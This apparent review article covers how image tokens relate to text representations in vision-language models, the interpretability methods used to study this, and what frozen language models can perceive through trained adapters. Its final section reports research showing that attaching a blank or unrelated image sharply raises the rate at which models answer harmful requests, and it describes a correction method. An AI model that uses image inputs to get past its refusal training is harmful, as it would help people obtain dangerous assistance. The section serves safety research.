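A frozen language model can describe pictures from image tokens that look nothing like its text embeddings, but researchers disagree about how. Some find that image tokens come to resemble text only in the later layers, which would mean that the language model does much of the translation. Others find recognisable meanings in the tokens as soon as they enter the model, which would mean that the encoder and adapter have already done most of it. Much of the disagreement arises because the two groups use different methods to interpret the vectors.

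### Five ways to interpret an image token

Each method takes an image token's vector h at some layer and looks for words or topics that describe it. The simplest method computes the cosine similarity between h and every text embedding in the language model's embedding table, then lists the closest few. This makes most sense at the input, because even a text token's vector moves away from its own embedding deeper in the network.

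The logit lens multiplies h by the output matrix, as if the current layer were the last one, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It works best near the end of the network. Because the output matrix is used to predict the next token, the lens can also return a continuation instead of a description. In an example from *LatentLens*, the logit lens returned "potato" for an image patch showing the written word "couch".

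A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train on the hidden vectors of one layer. It has a dictionary of thousands of directions dᵢ and rebuilds each vector as a weighted sum,

ĥ = Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ,

in which almost all the weights aᵢ are zero. Many of the directions respond to a single topic, so researchers can label them by looking at the texts that activate them. If the dictionary comes from text alone, a small error ‖h − ĥ‖² means that the image token consists of the same components as text.

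LatentLens compares h with the vectors of words in context. It ran almost 3 million short descriptions of image regions through each language model and stored word vectors from eight layers. The stored vector for "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks" contains information about the tower, whereas the embedding table has only one entry for "clocks".

The Jacobian lens takes the dot product of h with the kind of word direction that Murphy and Brostow rotated between models. This score estimates how strongly h favours that word after passing through the remaining layers. Because the estimate is linear, it is reliable only for small changes in h.

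### Evidence that the match comes late

The idea of a gradual match goes back to 2024, when Shukor and Cord described what they called implicit multimodal alignment. They gave images, video and audio to frozen language models of up to 7 billion parameters. The similarity between these inputs and text rose during adapter training and from layer to layer, although the training loss included no term for it.

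Image and text tokens were much more similar inside each layer than in the residual stream. In Vicuna, their similarity reached about 0.45 just after the attention step, compared with about 0.1 in the residual stream. Shukor and Cord's explanation is that normalisation gives both kinds of token a similar length within the layer, and the layer then adds similar updates to both. The original vectors remain in the residual stream, so the tokens stay in separate cones even as the updates bring them closer. The two kinds of token also depend on many of the same weights. When Shukor and Cord deleted the 30% of weights that mattered least for one image task, the reduced model did almost as well on other image tasks.

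They also found that greater similarity was associated with better benchmark scores and fewer hallucinations (descriptions of objects that are not in the picture). They conclude that poor alignment is the main cause of hallucination, but their evidence doesn't establish this. Some of it compares checkpoints from a single training run, and a model improves in many ways at once as it trains.

*The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026) links the gradual shift of image tokens towards text to how they enter the model. Image tokens placed in the input sequence moved closer to text over the layers, while image features fed separately into each layer stayed apart from text throughout. The evidence comes from three-dimensional projections, which may miss differences in the thousands of other dimensions.

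Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) make the most detailed case for late alignment in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They joined a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B with a single linear layer. Other researchers had already trained sparse autoencoders on text for every layer of Gemma-2-2B, and these still applied because the model's weights did not change.

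Venhoff and colleagues used 5,000 examples to measure how well the dictionaries rebuilt the image tokens and how many directions they needed. For another 1,000 examples, they took the three most active directions, excluding any that responded to too many inputs, and asked GPT-4o whether a description of any of them strongly matched something in the picture. They used text versions of the examples as a baseline. The reconstruction error, the number of active directions and the match in meaning all converged near layer 18 of 26. They conclude that image tokens are misaligned with the early layers.

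The reconstruction error is the weakest part of this evidence because it grows with any component that text vectors lack, even when the token also contains a recognisable concept. The match in meaning is more direct evidence, but each image has 256 tokens, and a test that keeps only the three strongest directions can miss a correct but weaker one.

Shanbhag and colleagues studied when the language model uses image information, mostly with 100 to 200 images and the 18-layer PaliGemma-3B. In their main experiment, they copied the image tokens' vectors from layers 2–4 into layers 15–17, and the output hardly changed. The average KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical, was 0.20, compared with 34.23 when they did the same to the text positions. They infer that the model processes text first and retrieves visual information only near the end.

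By layer 15, the text positions have had many layers in which to attend to the image. If they have already collected the relevant information, replacing the image tokens will have little effect, so the result doesn't show that retrieval happens late. When Shanbhag and colleagues copied the early vectors into the middle layers instead, the divergence was larger, at 0.89, which suggests that the middle layers use the image more than the last ones do. The high figure for text is unsurprising, because the copying overwrites the position from which the model predicts its next token.

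Their attention measurements are hard to interpret too. Attention to the average image token stayed below 0.001 in most layers and peaked at 0.0013 in layer 16, while the average text token received about 0.005. But PaliGemma has 1,024 image tokens here, so even 0.0009 per token would add up to 92% of all attention, and 0.0013 would add up to 133%. The published numbers therefore can't all be right. Switching off the 20 attention heads that attended most to the image reduced the share of accurate captions from 83% to 66% but left accuracy on questions at 68%.

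### Evidence of meaning at the input

*LatentLens* reports that most image tokens have a recognisable meaning at every layer. The study covered the nine combinations of frozen encoders and language models described earlier, plus six published vision-language models. GPT-5 received each picture with one patch outlined, along with the five words a lens had returned, and judged whether any of them fitted. Averaged over all 15 models and their layers, at least one word fitted for 68% of image tokens with LatentLens, 32% with the nearest text embedding and 24% with the logit lens. GPT-5's judgments matched those of human judges in 84% of 1,020 cases.

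The standard for passing was generous, since one suitable word out of five was enough, and that word could name an associated idea or something elsewhere in the picture. With an adapter trained for only 100 steps, about 12% of tokens passed, which gives a rough idea of the chance level. Far more passed with fully trained adapters.

Image tokens entering the language model were closest to text vectors from its middle layers, often layer 8 or 16. This is probably because the vision encoder has already mixed information between patches, while a text embedding contains nothing about the surrounding words. The image tokens then changed slowly, as expected for vectors with large norms. In the frozen models, their cosine similarity to their starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 into the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. Comparing image tokens with the embedding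 table is therefore a poor way to judge an adapter, since they may resemble text that the language model has partly processed.

Training on captions seems to produce these word-like meanings. A linear adapter did as well as a three-layer perceptron, and one-sentence captions did almost as well as long ones. But with an adapter trained only to answer whether an object was at the top or bottom of a picture, the share of tokens that passed fell from 72% to 38%. Most of the remaining matches were generic words such as "upper" and "background".

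In some published models, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, only about a third of tokens passed. A November 2026 update traces the largest drops to a few stored text vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most image tokens, whatever the picture showed. Centring and rescaling each dimension separately for images and text removed differences in mean and spread that had hidden many of the matches. Roughly 50 to 80% of tokens then passed at every layer in the three models with the largest drops.

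Lee and colleagues found that image tokens carry meaning in the early layers of a much larger frozen model, GLM-5.2, which has 743 billion parameters and 78 layers. They compared the scores for "dog" and "grass" at each patch of a photograph of a dog on grass. With the logit lens, "dog" scored higher than "grass" on the dog's patches only from the middle layers. With the Jacobian lens, it did so from layer 12, while "grass" still scored higher on the grass patches.

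Comparing only two words can mislead if the model favours one regardless of the image, so Lee and colleagues compared "dog" with "cat" on six photographs of each animal. The Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The logit lens was unreliable until about layer 50, and until about layer 45 it favoured "dog" even for the photographs of cats.

They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one vector as input, to separate objects from background. At the adapter's output, the probe reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning it scored a random object patch above a random background patch 96% of the time. The language model's layers raised the AUC by at most 0.03. This shows that the adapter's output already distinguishes objects from background, but not that it identifies the objects.

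Yet the same image tokens started far from text. The cosine similarity between the average image token and the average text token was 0.02 at the input, 0.46 at layer 12 and 0.91 at layer 77. At the input, the image tokens were also no closer to their nearest text embeddings than random vectors were (0.059 against 0.057).

In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) worked in the opposite direction, from words to pictures. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" at one layer of Gemma 3 4B and subtracted the average vector for 100 other words. They then adjusted the pixels of a plain grey image until the change in its vectors at that layer pointed in the same direction as the resulting word vector, and asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. If image and text vectors had nothing in common at that layer, the picture should have been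 unrecognisable.

At layer 1, GPT-5 recognised more than half of the animals and about 70% of the seasons. But the question named the category, and there are only four seasons to guess from. Without the hint, GPT-5 reliably recognised only animals. GPT-5 recognised almost no famous people or nationalities at any layer. Recognition collapsed around layers 15 to 20 in Gemma but not in InternVL 3, which Wybitul and colleagues tested only on animals. A failure may just mean the search for an image went wrong, so the method can demonstrate a match but cannot rule one out.

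### Do the findings conflict?

The same vectors can support both accounts. Suppose a hidden vector has three entries. The first is an offset that all image tokens share, the second represents "dog" and the third represents "grass". A patch of the dog is (10, 1, 0) and a patch of grass is (10, 0, 1). The text vectors for "dog" and "grass" are (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

The cosine similarity between the dog patch, (10, 1, 0), and the word "dog", (0, 1, 0), is 1/√101, or about 0.10. A sparse autoencoder whose dictionary covers only the two text directions would rebuild the patch as (0, 1, 0) and miss 100/101 of its squared length. By these measures, the patch is almost unrelated to text. But a linear probe that subtracts the third entry from the second classifies both patches correctly. The dog patch minus the image average, (10, 0.5, 0.5), and the word "dog" minus the text average, (0, 0.5,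 0.5), both equal (0, 0.5, −0.5).

Several results fit this picture. Wybitul and colleagues subtracted a baseline on each side and found a match at layer 1. The update to *LatentLens* did something similar and found matches that had not been visible in the raw vectors. Venhoff and colleagues measured the error of the whole vector, including any offset, and found that it fell in the late layers.

A large offset may still affect the language model, because it doesn't subtract separate averages for images and text. In the example, normalising the dog patch to length one shrinks its "dog" entry from 1 to about 0.1. A layer that responds to this entry in text would respond about a tenth as strongly to the image, unless other weights compensate. Researchers could therefore easily detect a concept at a layer where it has little influence.

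The late rise in cosine similarity also does not prove that image and text concepts have merged. Suppose the average image vector and the average text vector each have length 1 and are at right angles, so their similarity is 0. If the layers add the same vector of length 3 to both, at right angles to each, the similarity rises to 0.9, but any differences between individual tokens remain. This may be part of what happens in GLM-5.2, where Lee and colleagues could still largely separate image tokens from text tokens at the last layer.

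Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which image tokens skipped the first layers. The average benchmark score was 53.3 when the tokens entered at layer 5 and 51.3 when they entered at layer 10, compared with 52.7 for the ordinary model. The first few layers thus seem to do little useful processing of image tokens, which is consistent with the tokens' similarity to text from the middle layers.

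Processing inside the language model matters for some tasks. When Fan and colleagues trained a version without attention between image tokens, its score for locating a described object fell from 54.0 to 37.2, but its score on general questions stayed at 58.7. They also found that the nearest text embedding gave the correct label for only about 2% of the tokens inside an object's bounding box at the input, and about 10% after layer 7. So even if the adapter supplies most of the concepts, the language model still works out some relations between patches.

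Fan and colleagues go further and suggest that adapters give image tokens long vectors because long vectors bypass the early layers. Their evidence is that when they shortened a trained model's image tokens to a hundredth of their length, the early layers changed the tokens more and visual understanding got worse. But that model had trained with long vectors. The models in *The Unseen Bias* that trained with shorter image tokens from the start generally did better, so length seems to be something the rest of the model adapts to rather than a benefit in itself.

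### Does the language model use these meanings?

Finding a concept in a vector doesn't show that the concept affects the answer, though some methods give stronger evidence of such an effect than others.

| Instrument | What a clear result shows | What it cannot show about cause |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest text embedding | The token points in a similar direction to a word's input vector | Whether any layer responds to that direction |
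| Logit lens | The vector would favour a word if this were the last layer | What the remaining layers do with the vector |
| Sparse autoencoder | Directions learned from text also describe the image token | Whether those directions influence the answer |
| LatentLens | The token resembles a word in context | Whether the model processes the two in the same way |
| Jacobian lens | Moving along a direction should raise a word's score, on average | Whether the model relied on that direction for this image |
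| Linear probe | The vector contains the information | Whether the language model extracts it |

*LatentLens* acknowledges that it did not test how its interpretations relate to a model's behaviour. Vocabulary-based methods can also miss information that has no obvious name. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) used independent component analysis, which splits vectors into statistically independent parts without reference to words. Some parts corresponded to kinds of object and others to a token's position in the image.

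To test causation, Lee and colleagues changed the image tokens inside GLM-5.2. In photographs of dogs, they added the Jacobian lens's direction for "cat" to the tokens that covered the dog. The added vector was a fifth of those tokens' average length. "Cat" overtook "dog" in at least 22 of 24 tests (12 images at two layers each), and the written answers changed to match. Adding the same direction to the words of the question changed no results. Random directions of the same length changed at most one, as did the logit lens's direction for "cat". The model still gave the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the change mostly affected the kind of animal.

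This is good evidence that GLM-5.2 responds to these directions in image tokens, but the result did not replicate in smaller models. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the same procedure changed at most one answer in 12 at any strength, and the Jacobian lens detected little meaning in the early layers. Those models still named the animals correctly in the unaltered images. A language model can use image tokens whose meaning the lens barely detects, so a weak reading in the early layers does not mean the adapter has failed. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM-5.2 in family and training as well as size, so the comparison does not show which of these explains the different results.

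## How much can a frozen language model see through an adapter?

Unlike the language models in the PORTAL experiments, a frozen language model can't learn a new code for images, so any visual ability it gains has to come through the adapter. Lee and colleagues tested this at a much larger scale than earlier researchers. They joined the 743-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 to the vision encoder from Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, which has about 400 million parameters. They kept both frozen and trained only a projector of about 50 million parameters, or 0.007% of the size of the language model.

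### Training the projector

The projector had a head start, because Kimi already has one that turns the same encoder's features into inputs for Kimi's own language model. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear map with a shift, g(v) = Wv + c, from Kimi's text embeddings to those of the new language model. Kimi's projector ends in a linear layer, W₂h + b₂, and applying g to its output gives

W(W₂h + b₂) + c = (WW₂)h + (Wb₂ + c),

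which is just another linear layer. The conversion therefore adds no parameters, and it takes minutes on one graphics processor. It is only a rough starting point, since the best linear map between two models' embeddings leaves most of the squared error.

They then trained the projector on 131,072 conversations about images from 13 public collections, with questions and answers written by the newer Kimi K3. Every answer in this data followed an empty reasoning block, so as a side effect the models learned to reply without reasoning first. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, trained the same way, wrote out its reasoning in only 19% of its exam answers, even with its reasoning mode switched on.

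To undo this, Lee and colleagues added a stage of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The problems were 16,384 competition maths questions rendered as images, and the text prompt only asked the model to solve the problem in the picture. For the Qwen3 models, half of the reward was for the right answer and half for a proper, non-empty reasoning block. Training still changed only the projector, yet the models went back to reasoning. Image tokens can thus influence how a language model behaves, as well as the information it receives about the image. Lee and colleagues compare such effects to prompt instructions, which a stronger prompt can override.

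In the Qwen3 runs, the training loss plateaued for hundreds of steps and then dropped suddenly, in one case from 0.75 to 0.50 within 27 steps. Removing the image during the plateau raised the loss from below 1 to about 4, so the models were already using it. Lee and colleagues suggest that the projector had not yet converted the features into a form the frozen model could interpret.

### Scores with and without the image

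MMMU is an exam covering 30 university subjects, with pictures and diagrams, and MMMU-Pro is a harder version. BLINK tests perception, with six tasks on single images and eight that require comparing several. As a blind control, Lee and colleagues also ran the same model on the same questions without the images. They did the same for a second large language model, the 550-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Ultra. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

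| Benchmark | Random guessing | GLM-5.2, blind | GLM-5.2, with images | Nemotron, blind | Nemotron, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 26.4 | 63.6 | 71.4 | 60.9 | 67.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 12.2 | 42.3 | 56.8 | 39.7 | 56.9 |
| BLINK, single image | 41.9 | 41.7 | 50.9 | 41.2 | 56.6 |
| BLINK, several images | 37.1 | 37.8 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 46.9 |

The scores with images should be read against the blind scores, because a language model can often answer using its knowledge and the wording of the questions. Without the images, GLM-5.2 scored almost 30 points higher on MMMU than BLIP-2, the original Q-Former model, did with them (34.0%). On MMMU-Pro, the images added 14.5 points to GLM-5.2's score, equivalent to a quarter of the questions it had missed when blind.

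Images helped most when they contained data that the question left out. In accounting, where the numbers are often in a table, the MMMU score rose from 36.7% to 56.7%. In art it fell from 63.3% to 56.7%, a difference of about two questions.

On BLINK's single-image tasks, the gains ranged from 4.1 points for locating objects to 20.2 for relative depth and 24.4 for spatial relations. On one task, judging which of two marked surfaces is darker, the image lowered the score by 14.1 points, to 28.4%. This drop suggests that GLM-5.2 used the image but drew the wrong conclusion from it. Lee and colleagues instead describe the result as visual information overridden by the language model's prior expectations, but a model that fell back on those expectations should have scored the same as it did without the image.

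With several images, 44.5% of GLM-5.2's responses contained no answer that the scoring program could read, compared with 1.7% when blind. The program then picked an option at random. If those random picks were right at the average rate of 37%, GLM-5.2 was right about 42% of the time when it did answer. The training conversations had only one image each, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the ability to compare images does not emerge from such data at any size. Nemotron's results don't fit that conclusion well, because it trained on the same conversations and gained 8.8 points over its blind score, even though 30% of its responses were unreadable. By the same estimate, it was right about half the time when it answered.

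The newer GLM-5.3, with a projector trained using the same recipe, gained more from images than GLM-5.2 did. Its MMMU-Pro score rose from 41.9% without images to 62.9% with them, although the test settings for the two models differed slightly.

Lee and colleagues used this version to test damaged images. Turning the images grey made no clear difference to accuracy (63.8%), and neither did adding random noise with a standard deviation of a tenth of the colour range (63.2%). This noise typically moves a colour value by about 25 of its 255 steps, three times the usual limit for an adversarial image, but random changes are a much weaker test than changes chosen by an attacker. Noise ten times stronger cut accuracy from 62.7% to 41.3% on the questions reserved for this test, about the level of the blind control. Making the images 12 times brighter cut it to 45.2%. The result for grey images also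 shows that MMMU-Pro requires little fine visual detail.

### Does a larger language model see more?

To study the effect of model size, Lee and colleagues trained projectors for four frozen Qwen3 models, using the same data and settings for each. The BLINK scores are for the single-image tasks.

| Language model | MMMU-Pro before reinforcement learning | MMMU-Pro after | BLINK after |
|---|---|---|---|
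| Qwen3 4B | 26.5 | 31.9 | 44.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.6 | 41.3 | 47.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 44.5 | 45.3 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 44.4 | 43.4 | 52.6 |

Scores on MMMU-Pro rose up to 14 billion parameters and then levelled off. The blind scores stayed flat across the series, so the improvement depended on the images. However, it may come from better reasoning about the images rather than better perception of them. When the 14-billion-parameter model answered without reasoning, before reinforcement learning, it scored 33.2 on MMMU-Pro and 49.7 on BLINK, which tests perception. With reasoning switched on and the same image tokens, its MMMU-Pro score rose 11 points to 44.5, while its BLINK score barely changed, at 49.4.

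GLM-5.2 and Nemotron scored about 12 points higher on MMMU-Pro than the best Qwen3 models, but size is only one possible reason. They belong to other model families and were trained with different software, rewards and judges. They could also write up to 131,072 tokens per answer, compared with 6,144 for Qwen3, and reasoning helps a lot on MMMU-Pro. On single-image BLINK, GLM-5.2 did no better than Qwen3 32B, which is less than a twentieth of its size.

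### What more adapter training recovers

Adapter training can't supply visual detail that the encoder failed to capture. Lee and colleagues tested whether the encoder had captured it by training GLM-5.2's projector further on one kind of task at a time, with only 1,000 examples for each. When they repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B, they combined each question's images into a single picture and compared the probabilities the model assigned to the answer options. This method avoids unreadable answers, but its scores can't be compared with the earlier BLINK results.

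| BLINK task | GLM-5.2 before | GLM-5.2 after | Qwen3 32B before | Qwen3 32B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual correspondence | 26.2 | 56.4 | 26.2 | 53.5 |
| Visual similarity | 57.8 | 84.4 | 59.3 | 79.3 |
| Art style | 53.8 | 76.9 | 47.0 | 70.9 |
| Semantic correspondence | 23.7 | 40.3 | 26.6 | 28.1 |
| Object localisation | 47.5 | 63.1 | 45.9 | 59.0 |
| Functional correspondence | 23.8 | 33.8 | 19.2 | 16.9 |
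| Relative reflectance | 27.6 | 35.8 | 29.9 | 41.8 |
| Jigsaw | 50.7 | 56.7 | 46.7 | 57.3 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 45.8 | 40.8 | 37.5 |

Visual correspondence means finding the point in one picture that matches a marked point in another. GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from about the level of guessing among four options to above 56%. The encoder and language model had not changed, so the encoder must already have captured the necessary detail, and the frozen model was able to use it. The projector had limited accuracy because it had not yet learned to pass on enough of that detail.

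This also weakens an older explanation for the poor results of frozen models, that the projector is too small. The same 50 million parameters were enough for each of these tasks once the training data required them. But each task had its own projector, so a single one might not be able to learn them all. Accuracy on the other 13 tasks held steady or rose by up to 7.4 points, which is mildly encouraging but also suggests that part of every gain came from adapting to the combined pictures and the question format.

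The choice of language model made a difference on some tasks. On semantic correspondence, which involves matching the same part on different objects, such as the ears of two dogs, GLM-5.2 gained 16.5 points and Qwen3 only 1.4 with the same encoder and examples. These were single runs, and not every gain carried over to new material. On jigsaw puzzles, GLM-5.2's accuracy rose from 42% to 82% on unseen examples like those in its training, but by only 6 points on the BLINK benchmark.

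### The cost of keeping the language model frozen

Kimi K2.6 uses the same vision encoder, but its language model was trained jointly with the encoder. Kimi scored 79.4 on MMMU-Pro, according to Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.6* page, 22.6 points more than GLM-5.2 and 16.5 more than GLM-5.3. This result rules out the idea that the task itself limited the scores, which Lee and colleagues had inferred from the near-identical scores of GLM-5.2 and Nemotron.

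The difference in perception appears to be even larger. The page has no BLINK score for Kimi K2.6, but its predecessor scored 78.9 across all 14 tasks (*Kimi K2.5*, 2026). GLM-5.2 scores about 44 when its single-image and multi-image results are pooled, compared with 39 for guessing.

Kimi's language model is not GLM, so some of the difference could come from better general knowledge or reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models allow a closer comparison because they build on the same Qwen3 language models that Lee and colleagues froze. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) gives MMMU-Pro scores of 57.0, 60.4 and 68.1 for the versions with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters in reasoning mode. The frozen models scored 31.9, 41.3 and 43.4, so the jointly trained models were ahead by 19 to 25 points. Longer reasoning is unlikely to explain all of this, since the Qwen3-VL versions without a reasoning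 mode still scored 53.2, 55.9 and 65.3.

These comparisons put an upper limit on how much freezing hurts performance, because the jointly trained models had other advantages too. After an initial stage that trained only the adapter, Qwen3-VL trained on about 2 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as were used in the main training of the frozen Qwen3 models' projectors. It also has a different encoder and adds features from several of the encoder's layers to the first three layers of the language model. Isolating the effect of freezing would take a run with the same encoder and conversations but a trainable language model, which Lee and colleagues did not include. Their task-specific results suggest that better data alone would recover some of the difference.

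However, the frozen models benefited from earlier joint training. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2.5's encoder on about a trillion tokens to help a 16-billion-parameter language model write captions, then trained it with the full language model on 15 trillion more. Kimi K2.6 has the same architecture. GLM-5.2 therefore probably received an encoder that was already well suited to a language model, unlike one trained only on images.

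There is some direct evidence that language models benefit from training on images for longer. For *Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot compared training schedules with the same total amounts of text and image data. Introducing images at the start gave scores of 43.8 on visual reasoning and 65.7 on reading text in images. Introducing them after 80% of training, at a much higher share of the data, gave 39.0 and 61.5. The same seems to hold for models that turn text and images into vectors for search. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) notes that freezing a text-only model tends to limit its understanding of other kinds of input.

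Large developers report that joint training does little damage to a model's language skills, though the usual argument for freezing is that it might. The biggest Qwen3-VL model scored 81.8 on MMLU-Pro, a text-only exam, against 83.0 for its text-only counterpart, and did better on competition maths (74.7 against 70.3). Reinforcement learning on visual tasks raised Kimi K2.5's MMLU-Pro score from 84.7 to 86.4. The clearer advantage of freezing is that it takes little compute. Lee and colleagues used fewer than 6,000 GPU-hours for all their reported experiments. Freezing also leaves the language model's behaviour unchanged when there is no image.

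### Is the missing information destroyed, rearranged or ignored?

A detail in the encoder's features can fail to reach the answer because the adapter destroys it, because the adapter rearranges it into a form that is harder to use, or because the language model ignores it. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two measurements that help distinguish these causes.

The first measure, the neighbour-overlap ratio, is the share of an image's k nearest neighbours by encoder features that are also among its k nearest by image tokens, averaged over all images. Each image has one vector on each side of the adapter, the average of its features or tokens. Huh and colleagues used the same calculation to compare separate vision and language models.

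Li and colleagues tested LLaVA's projector, Idefics2's Perceiver Resampler and Qwen2.5-VL's patch merger. In LLaVA and Idefics2, about half of an image's nearest neighbours stayed the same after it passed through the adapter, and the share never exceeded 62%. In Qwen2.5-VL, only about 10% stayed the same.

To see whether this reordering did any harm, they searched a collection of bird photographs for ones showing the same species as a given photograph. With LLaVA, a correct match appeared among the first five results 21.8% of the time using the encoder features and 17.2% using the image tokens. With Idefics2, the figure fell from 30.8% to 25.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL, where the neighbours had changed most, it rose from 11.7% to 26.4%.

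Li and colleagues suggest that joint training explains the improvement. LLaVA's projector receives features from a frozen encoder that were already useful for comparing images. Qwen2.5-VL's encoder and patch merger were trained together, and only the merger's output had to be usable by the language model. Training did not require the features passed from the encoder to the merger to be well organised, so a low overlap between those features and the merger's output does not necessarily mean that anything was lost.

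The results above also depend on using the straight-line distance between vectors. When Li and colleagues used inner products instead, Qwen2.5-VL improved only from 24.2% to 26.7%. If its encoder features vary widely in length, those differences could have obscured differences in content under straight-line distance. Much of the improvement on that measure would then come from the adapter rescaling the vectors.

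For the second measurement, they trained a new network to rebuild each patch's encoder features from the image tokens. They standardised the features first, so a network that always returned the average should have an error of about 1. On COCO photographs, the error was 0.09 for LLaVA, 0.80 for Idefics2 and 1.07 for Qwen2.5-VL.

LLaVA's result is the best evidence that an adapter can rearrange visual features while losing little information. Its projector changed about half of each image's nearest neighbours, yet a small network could recover more than 90% of the variation in the original features from the projector's output. One would expect little loss from an adapter that turns every 1,024 numbers into 4,096.

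The high errors for the other two models are weaker evidence that adapters destroy information. Qwen2.5-VL's error was 1.07 on all five datasets, no better than returning the average, although its merger keeps 3,584 numbers out of every 5,120. The rebuilding network most likely failed to learn. Qwen2.5-VL and Idefics2 were both tested with a transformer as the rebuilding network, while LLaVA was tested with a simple perceptron. When Li and colleagues tried a transformer on LLaVA, the error on one dataset rose from 0.05 to 0.24, so the choice of network affects the result. They acknowledge that they can't tell a lossy adapter from a weak rebuilding network. The resampler that Cha and colleagues tested is stronger evidence, because the model using it scored no better than guessing on questions about position, even though the language model was trained with the resampler.

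Still, the rebuilding errors seem to be related to the models' mistakes. Idefics2 wrote much worse captions for the quarter of images that were hardest to rebuild than for the easiest quarter (a CIDEr score of 40.8 against 66.1). Complicated pictures may be harder both to rebuild and to describe, but that less easily explains LLaVA's results on questions from blind and partially sighted people. Larger errors in the patches that contained the answer went with wrong answers, while larger errors elsewhere went with right ones. In one example, LLaVA misread the fifth number in a photograph, and patches showing that number were among the ten with the largest errors.

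Yoon and colleagues found evidence that language models lose visual information they have received. In LLaVA-1.5, the image tokens' similarity to the encoder features fell sharply after the early layers. The researchers then trained a version that added the projector's output to the image tokens a second time, at layer 16 of 32, and scores improved on most benchmarks. The language model had already received the same vectors at its input, so it must have been losing useful information before that layer. Adding a training penalty for drifting away from the encoder features worked even better. Neither change helped much on MMVP, a test built around pictures that CLIP confuses, because the encoder never captured the differences between them.

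The language model in those experiments was trained along with the projector, so it may have learned to discard details that its captions and answers rarely needed. A frozen model cannot learn to do this, but it can still fail to use the information it receives. In GLM-5.2, a simple classifier could separate object patches from background almost perfectly at the adapter's output, yet giving the model images improved its object localisation by only 4.1 points. In BLINK's version of that task, the model chooses which of two boxes fits an object better, which requires more precision than the classifier needed. But further training of the projector alone raised accuracy by 15.6 points, so at least some of the missing information was already in the encoder's output, but GLM-5.2 could not use it until the projector changed its form.

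## Why do language models refuse less reliably once images are connected?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly with text examples. Those refusals can become less reliable once a vision encoder is connected, even when the image has nothing to do with the request. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) measured this effect with VLSafe, a set of 1,110 harmful requests that a model can answer without looking at the accompanying photograph. They sent each request with its photograph, with a blank image and with no image. The unsafe rate is the share of replies that a separate language model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged unsafe.

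LLaVA-1.5 with the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna had an unsafe rate of 1.91% with text alone, 56.87% with a blank image and 61.53% with the original photographs. The blank image had almost the full effect, so the content of the photographs can't be the main cause. When a written caption replaced the photograph, the rate was only 5.52%, so extra information about the scene isn't the cause either.

The difference was smaller for 330 requests that people had worded to get around safety training. On these, the unsafe rate was 12.73% with text alone and 23.94% with a blank image.

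### Moving internal states back towards text

Liu and colleagues attribute the less reliable refusals to the representation gap. They argue that text-only safety training taught the language model to refuse when its internal states fell in certain regions, and that image tokens, through attention, pull the states at later positions away from those regions. As evidence, they plotted the state at the last input token, from which the model predicts the start of its reply. Inputs with an image formed separate clusters from inputs without one.

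The plot alone supports little of this account. A model that uses images has to respond differently when given one, and a two-dimensional plot of the largest differences can't show whether those differences affect refusal.

As a simplified example, suppose the model scores each request along some internal direction and refuses if the score exceeds 1. In text, harmful requests score 2 and harmless ones score 0. If an image lowers every score by 1.5, harmful requests score 0.5 and the model answers them. If an image raises every score by 1.5, harmless requests score 1.5 and the model refuses them too. In both cases the two kinds of request are still 2 apart, so subtracting the shift would restore the original behaviour.

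Liu and colleagues' method, Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM), attempts this subtraction while the model runs, without changing its weights. It corrects the state at the last token in every layer:

h* = h(image) + α [h(text) − h(blank)].

The three states on the right come from the same request with its own image, without an image, and with a meaningless image. α sets the strength of the correction. The term in brackets reverses the change that a meaningless image causes, so the effects specific to the actual image should remain. If the actual image is blank and α is 1, the corrected state is exactly the text-only state.

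One version of CMRM computes the difference separately for each request. The other uses a single direction for all requests, the first principal component of the differences in a separate set of examples. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove the shift that all requests share, so this version makes most sense if the researchers skipped that step.

Both versions brought the unsafe rate on VLSafe close to its text-only level. ShareGPT4V in the table has the same design as LLaVA-1.5 but was trained on more detailed captions.

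| Model | Text only | Blank image | Original image | Original image, shared CMRM | Original image, per-request CMRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 1.91 | 56.87 | 61.53 | 5.41 | 3.15 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.68 | 38.51 | 31.80 | 4.95 | 0.79 |
| ShareGPT4V | 4.13 | 52.36 | 57.09 | 1.91 | 1.46 |

The correction's measured side effects were small. Accuracy on science questions fell from 68.03% to about 66% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and hardly changed for the larger one. The smaller model's average response time on VLSafe rose by 22 to 26%, from 1.13 seconds to about 1.4. On the other set of requests, where replies took longer, it rose by 1 to 3%. The correction had to cover nearly all the layers. When Liu and colleagues corrected only layers 5 to 24 of 32, the unsafe rate was 16.94%, compared with 4.32% when they corrected all layers in the same test.

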